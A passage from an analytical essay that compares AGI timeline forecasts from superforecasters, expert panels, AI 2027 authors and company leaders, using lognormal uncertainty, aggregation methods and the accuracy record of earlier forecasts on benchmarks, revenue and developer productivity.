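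All of them could start from the same figure of 1.5 hours for the best model at the time. Going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in just over eight months requires task length to double about every seven months, and at that pace it would pass eight hours around September 2027. Both groups therefore expected progress to slow after 2026, and the experts expected a bigger slowdown. METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed, so the superforecasters' date looks better so far.

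LEAP's many economists and policy specialists may know no more about machine learning than superforecasters do, which weakens this comparison. But the forecasts of the panel's computer scientists have not differed noticeably from those of the economists or the superforecasters.

Specialists can also underestimate AI progress in their own fields. In a study of biological risk that the institute published in July 2025, they predicted that AI would match expert virologists at solving laboratory problems years later than it did. They knew the biology, but they also needed to know what the latest models could do.

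So the strongest form of the criticism is that generalists paid too little attention to recent results. In 2021 and 2022 many of them, along with many machine-learning researchers, had not realised how quickly language models were improving. That probably made the superforecasters' AGI dates somewhat later. The effect can't have been enormous, because in the XPT's follow-up survey the AI specialists' probability of AGI by 2070 was only seven percentage points higher than the superforecasters'.

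LEAP's computer scientists understand machine learning, and most of them don't expect AGI within a few years. This refutes a stronger version of the charge, that anyone who understood machine learning would expect AGI that soon. Company leaders may have seen results that those computer scientists haven't, or may draw different conclusions from the same results, but superforecasters' lack of technical training can't explain why so many trained people also disagree with the leaders.

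## How wide uncertainty moves a median later

Superforecasters might give later dates for AGI than other people simply because they are less sure when it will arrive. Suppose Ana and Ben both think AGI is most likely to arrive in 2031. Ana would be surprised if it took until 2040, while Ben thinks it could easily take a century. Ben's median year will be much later than Ana's, even if they agree about everything AI can do today.

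Uncertainty about AGI's date is lopsided because AGI can't arrive before today. If a forecaster thinks the most likely date is five years away, AGI can come at most five years earlier than that, but it can come centuries later or never. As she becomes less sure, most of the probability she takes away from that date has to go to later ones.

### The likeliest year and the median year

The *mode* is the most likely value. A *lognormal distribution*, a curve that rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly, is a simple way to show how the mode differs from the median. If a forecaster uses this distribution for the wait until AGI, the logarithm of the wait follows an ordinary bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. A larger *σ* means she is less certain. With a *σ* of 1, she gives about a two-thirds chance that the wait will be between 1/2.7 and 2.7 times her median.

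Her median wait is e^*μ*. The height of the curve at a wait of *t* years is proportional to (1/*t*) × e^(−(ln *t* − *μ*)²/2*σ*²). The factor 1/*t* favours shorter waits, which moves the peak to ln *t* = *μ* − *σ*². Therefore:

median wait = likeliest wait × e^(*σ*²)

The table applies this to forecasters who all consider a wait of five years the likeliest.

| *σ* | Chance of AGI within five years | Median wait | Wait for a 90% chance |
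|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 6 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 16% | 14 years | 49 years |
| 1.2 | 12% | 21 years | 98 years |

The most and least certain of these forecasters agree on the most likely year for AGI, but their medians are fifteen years apart. All three think AGI probably won't arrive by the year they consider most likely.

Delays are one reason for the long tail. If AGI needed five more stages of research, each with a 75% chance of taking one year and a 25% chance of taking three, a forecaster who assumed the most likely outcome at every stage would predict AGI in five years. But the chance of no delays would be only 0.75⁵, or 24%, and the median wait would be seven years.

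### The dates in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. They considered that the most likely single year when they published the scenario, but their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2028 for AGI, and his co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2031.

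By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035. Several newspapers reported that the forecasters had pushed back their predictions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others compared the year previously considered most likely with dates that were closer to medians. Some articles also implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The authors wrote to the newspapers but received only one reply, which denied any mistake.

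The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Lifland's median had moved by about three and a half years, but comparing 2027 with his new median makes the change look more than twice as large. The authors admit that they had not reported their old medians very prominently, which was partly responsible for the confusion.

In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) describes the full probability curve behind one of Kokotajlo's forecasts, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The curve's tail was even longer than a lognormal's. A lognormal curve with a 27% chance by its peak and a median five years away reaches 90% after about 11 years, but Kokotajlo's took about 25.

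Ord warns that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". One of his readers thought it was misleading to set the scenario in the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. Lifland replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing and that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. He thought the most likely year was a fair choice if the authors were open about it and it wasn't an extreme date in their forecasts.

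The authors' forecasts have since moved earlier again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Anyone who puts that chance above 50% now has a median of 2027 or earlier, so 2027 is no longer just an early possibility for them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the main new evidence concerns the automation of AI research and doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts in other fields.

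### What a chance of "never" does to the median

A forecaster may also think that AGI might not arrive this century, or ever. If *p* is her probability that it arrives before 2100, her overall median is the year by which her probability of arrival, conditional on arrival before 2100, reaches 50%/*p*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey of the LEAP panel, the median expert's *p* was 80%, so the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, which puts the overall median at about 2057.

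The next table keeps the experts' conditional dates and changes only the chance that AGI arrives this century.

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Overall median year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2050 |
| 90% | 2053 |
| 80% | 2057 |
| 67% | 2065 |
| 50% | 2100 |

If the probability of AGI by 2100 is below 50%, the median date falls after 2100 or doesn't exist. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their overall median would be about 2054 if their later dates were spread out like the experts'.

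Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its medians are therefore earlier than they would be if it allowed for laws and pauses. LEAP's panelists have to allow for these because they are asked what will actually happen.

### Combining many forecasts

A group's median also depends on how the organisers combine individual forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Averaging the years people name gives absurd results because a few people name enormous numbers. When researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their median answer was 50 and the average was about 457,000.

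The survey's organisers instead averaged the probabilities for each calendar year. The researchers' 2047 date for HLMI is the year when that average reaches 50%. The headline dates from the XPT and LEAP are medians of the forecasters' own medians, which give less weight to a confident minority. Suppose a fifth of a group is nearly certain that AGI will arrive by 2040 and everyone else almost rules it out. The average probability is about 20%, but the median is close to zero.

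Most of the researchers gave full automation of labour very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, while a minority gave high ones. Adamczewski found that using medians makes a group look more certain than averaging its probabilities does, because medians produce a narrower combined curve.

Adamczewski's own summary takes medians and merges the questions about tasks and occupations. It gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends publishing the 20% and 80% dates instead of the 50% date. He has very little confidence that medians are better than averages, and chose them mainly because they give the same answer whether he combines years or probabilities.

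LEAP's charts can mislead in a similar way. The bands around the median forecast show how much the experts' medians differ from one another, and Murphy and colleagues warn that they are not confidence intervals. If every expert had a median of 2050, the band would have no width, even if they all thought AGI might take two centuries.

### Testing the explanation on the 2022 forecasts

If the superforecasters in the XPT had differed from the experts only in being less certain, both groups should have had the same most likely year, and the superforecasters' dates should have been much more spread out. The table shows Hadshar's figures for each group's 5%, 50% and 95% dates for "advanced AI", with the number of years from 2022 in brackets. The last row shows what extra uncertainty alone would have produced, using a lognormal forecast with the experts' most likely year and the superforecasters'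 median.

| | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by | Longest wait divided by shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2035 (13 years) | 2060 (38 years) | 2120 (98 years) | 7.5 |
| All experts | 2029 (7 years) | 2046 (24 years) | 2097 (75 years) | 10.7 |
| Extra uncertainty alone | 2029 (7 years) | 2060 (38 years) | 2215 (193 years) | 26 |

The superforecasters' range is wider than the experts' in years, at 85 to 68, but narrower in proportion to the wait for AGI. It is also far narrower than it would have to be if extra uncertainty alone explained their later median. All three of the superforecasters' dates are later than the experts', including the earliest, which should be almost the same for both groups if they differed only in how uncertain they were.

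Nobody in the XPT gave a most likely year, but the peak of a lognormal curve fitted to each group's range provides an estimate. The estimates are about 2036 for the experts and 2048 for the superforecasters, and this 12-year gap is nearly as large as the gap between the medians. If the superforecasters had kept their most likely year but been proportionally as uncertain as the experts, their median would have been about 2066 instead of 2060.

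Answers to the XPT question about Nick Bostrom support the same conclusion. A wider curve with the experts' most likely year and the superforecasters' median would give roughly a 4% chance that he affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave 1% and the experts gave 3%, so the superforecasters were more confident that AGI would not come soon.

These group ranges may not match what any one person believed, because each date is the median of a separate set of answers. For example, suppose three forecasters give these dates:

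| | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2030 | 2045 | 2060 |
| Forecaster B | 2035 | 2060 | 2300 |
| Forecaster C | 2060 | 2090 | 2120 |

The medians are 2035, 2060 and 2120, the same as the superforecasters' figures, although none of the three gave that range. Individual superforecasters could therefore have been much less certain than the group's range suggests.

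The proportional comparison also depends on counting from 2022. A forecaster who thought AGI was impossible for at least ten years might count from 2032 instead, which would make the superforecasters' range look much wider in proportion. But ruling out the next ten years is itself a belief that AGI is far off, so the wider range wouldn't show that uncertainty alone caused the late median.

### The distance to the company leaders

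Uncertainty matters more when comparing the LEAP panel with company leaders, who give early or likely dates instead of medians. The experts' answers closely match a lognormal curve with a median wait of 31 years from 2026 and a *σ* of 1.

| Chance of AGI | LEAP experts' date | Date from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2039 | 2039 |
| 40% | 2050 | 2050 |
| 60% | 2065 | 2066 |
| 80% | 2100 | 2098 |

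The curve peaks in about 2037, only eight years after the end of Demis Hassabis's range in 2029, while the panel's overall median is 28 years after 2029. Part of the apparent gap therefore comes from comparing a leader's expected date with a panel's median.

The rest is a real disagreement. If Hassabis thought 2029 was the most likely year and was as uncertain as the panel, his median would be about 2034, still 23 years before the panel's. When two forecasters have the same *σ*, each one's median wait is e^(*σ*²) times their most likely wait, so the gap between their medians is also e^(*σ*²) times the gap between their most likely years. With a *σ* of 1, an eight-year gap in most likely years becomes a gap of about 23 years in medians.

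Greater uncertainty on the panel's side can't account for the whole difference either. A lognormal curve that peaked in 2029 and had a median of 2057 would reach 20% by 2035 but wouldn't reach 80% until about 2138. The experts' dates for those probabilities were 2039 and 2100. The experts' curve implies about a 3% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, whereas Anthropic was almost certain that powerful AI would exist by then.

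### When doubt moves a median earlier

Forecasters with early dates often move them later because they distrust their own models. In April 2025 the *AI 2027* team's models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland chose 2030, partly in case the models were wrong. In August 2026 he wrote in the AI Futures Project update that 2030 looked more accurate than the later model's date. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought their new model was too confident about when AI would be able to replace a company's human programmers. He lowered its probability of this happening by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

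Doubt can also move a late median earlier. Ord argues that because well-informed people disagree so much, everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Suppose a forecaster starts with the LEAP experts' probabilities, then gives a one in four chance that the company leaders are right and AGI will arrive by 2030. Her probability of AGI by any later year becomes 25% plus three quarters of her original probability. This total reaches 50% in the year her original probability reaches one third, so her median moves from 2057 to about 2046.

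The superforecasters were in a similar position in 2022, because the XPT's experts, Metaculus users and Samotsvety all expected AGI sooner than they did. If the superforecasters had given those groups' views more weight, their median would have been earlier.

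## What the forecasting record since 2022 shows

Whether the superforecasters should have deferred more to other groups in 2022 depends partly on who has been right since then. It is too early to judge forecasts of AGI by 2050, but forecasters also made predictions that people can now check, including some about test scores and company revenues.

### Four AI results in the XPT

Of the 38 XPT questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025, four were about AI's performance on tests. Forecasters had predicted the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. They had also predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute worked out how much probability each group had given to what happened:

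| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

All four results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and the specialists had given them 24.6%.

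The same general improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so anyone who underestimated it was likely to be wrong on all four. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent.

Suppose both groups think AI progress will be either fast or slow. If it is fast, each of the four results has an 80% chance, and if it is slow, each has a 5% chance. The superforecasters give fast progress a 5% probability and the specialists give it 25%. For any single result, the superforecasters' probability is then about 9% and the specialists' about 24%, much like the real figures. For all four together, the probabilities are about 2% and 10%, a ratio of 5 to 1. Adding more tests would not raise that ratio, because the groups disagree only about how likely fast progress is.

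A reader who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now lean towards the specialists' view of AI progress. A ratio of 5 to 1 would raise the weight on that view from 50% to 83%, and the average ratio of about 2.5 to 1 would raise it to 71%. The tournament had so few AI specialists that a few unusual answers could have changed these ratios considerably.

### Climate technology and simple trends

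The experts had no such advantage in climate technology, where forecasters expected too much progress instead of too little. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

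In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to exceed expectations. Six results are too few to distinguish that explanation from real insight into AI, but they make the experts' success on the AI questions less impressive.

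Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

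Superforecasters' reliance on historical trends was therefore sensible for most of the tournament's subjects. But they may have extended the wrong trends for AI, since they gave low probabilities to the scores that AI reached.

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

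### A survey of people who expected AGI soon

The XPT's participants mostly expected AGI to take decades. A survey of forecasts about 2025 tested people who expected it much sooner. AI Digest recruited the 421 forecasters mainly through its AI newsletter and X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. About three quarters had professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less.

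Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Test | Score at the end of 2024 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
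| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents expected AI to make large gains, and it did. Their largest error was on cybersecurity. Judging by the reasons a few dozen people gave, some had not extended the existing trend in scores, and others thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

Respondents were less accurate about events outside the tests. OpenAI rates the dangers of its models as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise its ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own, and it did. It also raised the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers from medium to high, which they had given only a 30% chance. Many had doubted that AI could invent new threats, and paid too little attention to how much it could help people with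 only basic training.

The largest miss was on revenue. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the three companies were earning $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that included out-of-date revenue for OpenAI. The true figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

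They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual share was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% a year earlier.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 generally predicted higher test scores than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is little evidence about superforecasters with dates around 2060, because almost everyone in the survey expected HLMI by 2040.

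People who expect AGI to arrive late don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between him and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* is how much they think one can infer from benchmark scores about how far away AGI is.

### Early results from LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to track the accuracy of LEAP's panelists, but it doesn't seem to have published a report on it yet. Benjamin Todd, a panelist since August 2025, made an early comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), where he scored his own forecasts alongside other people's.

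| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd said 32%, more than most panelists | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | Todd said 23%, well above every group's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most people said about 3 hours | Passed in spring 2026 |
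| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people said 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters said $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd's comparison is biased toward finding underestimates, because he made it before most of the deadlines. A forecast that AI will score 32% by December is proved too low as soon as AI scores 33%, but nobody can prove a forecast of 97% too high until the year ends. For example, his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. The bias can't explain errors as large as those on the mathematics and programming tests, though, where AI had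 beaten an unusually bold forecast for the end of 2026 by the end of 2025.

Todd says he made errors because he didn't know in early 2025 whether AI would keep improving at its faster 2024 pace or return to the earlier one, and he often chose a number halfway between the two. The faster pace continued. Trend extrapolation therefore has the same weakness as base rates, since the forecaster must first decide how much of the past to include.

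He also misjudged how scores rise from a low level. If a score doubles every few months, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a two-point gain at the start and expects more small gains will make forecasts that are far too low.

AI researchers made the same kind of error. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, in which the median date for AI to solve an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

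On test scores, people who expected fast progress have clearly been more accurate. The XPT's specialists came closer than its superforecasters. The AI Digest's respondents came closer still, but they were forecasting only one year ahead and could see how quickly scores had risen since 2022. Forecasts in Jacob Steinhardt's earlier contests were also generally too low.

### Developers who thought AI was saving them time

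High scores on programming tests led many people to expect that AI would make programmers much faster. In early 2025 METR tested this with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI.

In METR's trial, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach (2026) notes that they nevertheless believed AI had made them 20% faster. METR had also asked experts to predict the result and had told them how experienced the developers were. One of the trial's authors wrote, in a comment reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, that the experts were still "dramatically over-optimistic about speedup".

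In this case, specialists expected too much from AI. Earlier research may have misled them, because much of it relied on self-reports or on small, self-contained tasks. The economist Anders Humlum told Fortune that many real tasks are harder than typing a request into ChatGPT, and that experienced workers already have a lot of knowledge that helps them do the job.

The result soon became a poor guide to newer AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals ran from a considerable saving to a 9% increase in time taken, so neither result rules out AI having made no difference.

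The researchers distrusted even these figures because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back certain tasks in case METR made them do the work without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial can miss a large benefit from AI if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time she needs for two fifths of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her 20% of her time overall, but the trial will show no saving if she submits only the tasks on which AI makes no difference.

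METR therefore thinks that its later estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the increase. The 2025 result is still evidence that AI was less useful in that setting than experts expected, and that people can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

METR has since tried a different design, in which everyone does the same task using one of two AI models. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot with a single task, and it didn't measure how people would have done without AI.

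Measuring how much AI speeds up a task can also overstate its benefit. In a survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating, because AI can change which tasks people choose. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of days, but without AI she might never have built it. Writing code is only 25% to 35% of software development, according to Dubach. Doubling the speed of that part makes the whole process only about 14% to 21% faster.

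The evidence on AI's real-world effects doesn't consistently favour either side. Forecasters underestimated AI revenue and, in late 2025, slightly underestimated the use of AI at work. Experts overestimated AI coding tools in early 2025, and people who expected AGI soon thought the public would be more worried by now. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment so far.

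The writer Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, thinks that models become more impressive at the pace predicted by people with early AGI dates, but more useful at the pace predicted by people with late ones. Revenue is the main exception to this slower growth in usefulness. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But revenue measures what customers will pay, and the developers in METR's first trial might have happily paid for tools that were slowing them down.

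### AI against the superforecasters

Superforecasters have also had to predict when AI would match them at forecasting. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver said this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters.

In LEAP's fifth wave, which the institute published in February 2026, panelists predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters on this test. The median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who simply extended the trend in AI's scores had long expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027.

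The trend seems to have been the better guide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still score at least as far behind them as it did about 41% of the time by chance, so the result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

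ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Some are about data such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often require judgement about unusual events. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on this second kind.

Good Judgment had objected to this kind of comparison a few months earlier, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It pointed out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in a single round in 2024, while AI systems answer new questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for question difficulty, which adds uncertainty. Many questions also reward access to data more than judgement.

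Good Judgment added that AI companies get many attempts, so one may eventually beat the superforecasters by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real systems are not independent, since many use the same models, but more attempts still make a lucky win more likely.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to stress these weaknesses. The institute accepts several of them, though, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also argued that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on questions from prediction markets, but Cassi's system had overtaken them on those questions by July.

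Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. Metaculus hides the professionals' answers from the AI systems, and its questions have included the price of US petrol and the global temperature in a given month. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average lead of its professional forecasters over a team of the best AI systems:

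| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead is so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. They are a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters, but their results make it unlikely that AI's success on ForecastBench comes only from how the institute designed the benchmark.

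Some skilled forecasters have changed their minds as a result. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks it is close to doing so, because it can do a week's research in half an hour and needs judgement less often than he had assumed. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in their success, though he had published his doubts only a year earlier.

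Cowen was therefore much closer than Silver. LEAP's forecasts can't be scored yet, because the question was about beating the superforecasters and AI had only matched them overall by July. If AI pulls ahead before 2028, all three groups will have predicted too late a date, but the superforecasters will have been the closest. That would be an exception to their record on other tests, in a field they know unusually well. Many of them gave early dates partly because they rightly thought the test favoured AI.

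AI's forecasting record doesn't show that it can settle when AGI will arrive. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how AI's accuracy declines on less traditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Like superforecasters, AI systems earned their records on short-range questions, so AI forecasts for 2050 are as hard to check as those of superforecasters.

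### From test scores to AGI dates

Accurate forecasts of test scores are only modest evidence for an early AGI date. The AI Digest's respondents were about equally accurate whether they expected HLMI before or after 2030, and the XPT's most accurate participants had no distinctive views about long-run risks. If short-range accuracy strongly favoured one view of the distant future, these comparisons should have shown some sign of it.

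The XPT results can still be used to roughly adjust the AGI forecasts. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and the AI specialists gave 46%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 33%. Raising the specialists' weight to between 71% and 83%, as the four AI results suggest, gives 39% to 42%. This adjustment is probably too large, because it assumes that accuracy in forecasting test scores carries over fully to forecasting AGI.

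By this measure, the superforecasters' 2022 dates were too late, but not absurdly so. In spring 2026, the LEAP superforecasters' answers implied a little over a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is about what they would have forecast from this evidence alone.

The record supports company leaders more than it did in 2022, but still not enough to establish their AGI dates. Todd thinks that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have done well. Tripling the time in Demis Hassabis's forecast would put AGI between 2032 and 2035, still more than a decade before the LEAP medians. However, delays may be longer outside fast-moving fields such as coding.

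Trend extrapolation, which no group clearly beat in the XPT, can't fill this gap by itself. FrontierMath scores rose from 24% to 94% in less than two years, and a forecaster could have predicted that rise by extending the trend without learning when AI will be able to do a lawyer's or a manager's whole job.

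## Observations by 2030 that would tell the two sides apart

An observation can help settle a disagreement only if the two sides gave it different probabilities. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while AI specialists gave a 9% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

If Bostrom says yes, a reader who trusted both groups equally should raise her trust in the specialists from 50% to 90% (9/(9 + 1)), because they gave that outcome a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%. If he doesn't, her trust in the superforecasters should rise only to 52% (99/(99 + 91)), because they gave that outcome a 99% chance and the specialists gave it 91%.

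The absence of AGI by 2030 would therefore be only weak evidence for the superforecasters over these specialists. It would be strong evidence against anyone who had thought AGI by 2030 very likely. Compared with someone who gave it a 90% chance, trust in the superforecasters would rise to 99/(99 + 10), or 91%.

The 9% is the median of only five people's answers. If we instead use the 3% that XPT experts of all kinds gave, a yes would raise trust in the experts to 75%, and a no would leave trust in the two groups almost equal.

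Superforecasters and experts on the LEAP panel now agree so closely that few results before 2030 could show which group is more accurate. The panel disagrees more with company leaders, who mostly expect AGI by about 2030, while the panel's median forecasts are around 2050.

### Choosing what to watch

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of finding informative questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate considerably and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would think extinction was if the event did or didn't happen.

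The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which depends on both the size of the update and the chance of having to make it. The same idea works for AGI dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, and measures a question's value by how many percentage points she expects the answer to move her:

| Event | Her probability of the event | AGI by 2035 if it happens | AGI by 2035 if it doesn't | Expected change |
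|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company replaces all its researchers with AI | 2% | 80% | 18.8% | 2.4 points |
| AI completes a month-long research project alone | 40% | 32% | 12% | 9.6 points |

The month-long project is four times as informative, although the mass replacement would be far more dramatic.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, scored 1.68% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.14% for a popular question about machines matching human intelligence.

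That ranking would probably change if it were about AGI dates instead of extinction, since a sceptic can expect AGI and still think it harmless. Also, only eight people rated most of the questions. Even good questions may not bring opponents much closer. The best one in the institute's adversarial collaboration would have closed only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, covered AI that speeds up AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes questions on programming skill, hiring, the value of technology companies and the construction of data centres.

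The data-centre question is a poor test of AGI dates. Experts expected the largest centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, and superforecasters 86, up from 36 in 2024. Companies build for the demand they expect, so a building boom is compatible with AGI in 2030, AGI in 2050 or a bubble.

### Benchmarks that both sides expect AI to pass

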